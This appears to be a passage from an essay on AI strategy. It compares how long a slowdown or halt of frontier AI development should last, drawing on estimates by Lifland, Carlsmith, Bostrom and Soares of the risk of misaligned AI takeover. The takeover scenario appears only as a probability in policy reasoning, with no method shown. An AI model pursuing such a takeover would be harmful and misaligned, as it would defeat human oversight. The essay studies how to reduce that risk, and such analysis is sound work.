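A long slowdown might be worthwhile even if alignment research gained little from it. Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, wants the transition to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists other problems that the scenario's authors hope a slowdown would ease, including mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few companies or countries, and a lack of time for governments to make policy.

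Lifland's estimates give a rough idea of how much these benefits matter. Under Plan D, he thinks there is a 25 percent chance of avoiding misaligned takeover and a 10 percent chance of a great future. If a great future requires avoiding takeover, then 40 percent of the futures that avoid it are great. Under Plan A, the share is almost 60 percent. If Plan A only prevented takeovers and left that share unchanged, it would raise the chance of a great future from 10 percent to about 29 percent. Lifland puts the chance at 42 percent, so about 13 of the 32 points gained come from the higher share.

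These other benefits could keep the later years valuable after alignment research has slowed. Voters and governments can't adapt a hundred times faster just because AI researchers work that fast. Kokotajlo expects society to change faster when people have AI advisers, but at a pace that still depends partly on human thinking.

Members of a lasting agreement can also extend the slowdown, while a company that is using up its lead cannot. Under Plan A, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. The Astral Codex Ten essay proposes handing some powers to trusted AIs, which could then take until 2100 to make superintelligence safe.

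The option to extend is most useful when nobody knows how long a crucial technique will take. A government could have this option without committing to a ten-year pause. A three-month pause under an agreement that both sides could verify and renew might be worth much more than a three-month pause by one company, even if researchers made the same progress in each. Carlsmith particularly emphasizes preparing such brakes in advance, so that countries can use them if evidence of danger strengthens.

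He also warns that enforcing international restraint could make the future worse by concentrating power over AI in very few hands or giving authoritarian governments time to catch up, so he is unsure whether some kinds of restraint would do more good than harm. Lifland's estimates assume that Plan A improves the distribution of power, partly because public research would let dozens of companies reach the same level.

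### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Carlsmith compares the safety gained by waiting with the other dangers people face in the meantime. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers at once, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by just 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on which danger matters more. He thinks alignment research could easily lower the risk by that much each year for at least a few years, and possibly for much longer.

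In the AI Futures Project's figures, the later nine years remove an average of 2.8 points a year. They easily pass Carlsmith's test, even though a month in that period seems to be worth less than a tenth as much as a month in the first year. Returns can therefore diminish a great deal before it makes sense to stop.

Bostrom's calculation for people now alive requires a larger fall in risk to justify waiting, since he assumes that 2.5 percent of them die with each year of delay. If the risk fell by the same proportion every year, from 40 percent to 15 percent over nine years, waiting another year would be worthwhile until the risk reached about 19 percent, after roughly seven years. Bostrom prefers shorter pauses because in his model safety progress is fastest at the start.

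This makes Bostrom the clearest sceptic about a long delay, but not about a short one. His position depends partly on diminishing returns and partly on whose lives he counts. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations, so the same fall in risk can justify a longer wait. He still rejects the idea that developers should always wait for a formal proof of safety, because other catastrophes could happen in the meantime. For example, if AI made engineered pandemics much more likely during the slowdown, it would be best to stop waiting sooner.

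### A halt without a deadline

Soares and other researchers at MIRI want a much longer halt for a different reason. Carlsmith cites a 2025 treaty proposal by Aaron Scher of MIRI and colleagues that aims only to stop further progress. In his comment on *AI 2040*, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts it would work. He prefers Plan S, a global shutdown of frontier AI development.

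He expects people who work with AIs on alignment to reach wrong answers. He thinks honest researchers would conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people would probably ignore them. If so, a three-month slowdown is too short, but ten years of the same research might also fail, while making developers more confident.

Extra time could still help if people used it differently. Carlsmith notes that people who are very pessimistic about current methods might use a halt to look for ways to make human researchers more capable. The returns would then have an extreme threshold shape, because alignment research might make little progress for decades before the more capable researchers could begin. He doubts that countries could keep a ban in place for decades, and considers research on real AI systems the main purpose of restraint.

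The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S might be better than Plan A, but recommends Plan A because it expects a shutdown agreement to collapse within about ten years. The race would then restart, and alignment researchers would have learned less because they would have had no stronger models to study. MIRI's position therefore depends on alignment being very hard and on a shutdown lasting longer than the AI Futures Project expects.

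Soares sees some hope even in Plan A, because its research might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to stop altogether. In that case, the most valuable month would be the one in which the leaders were convinced, whether or not researchers had come any closer to solving alignment.
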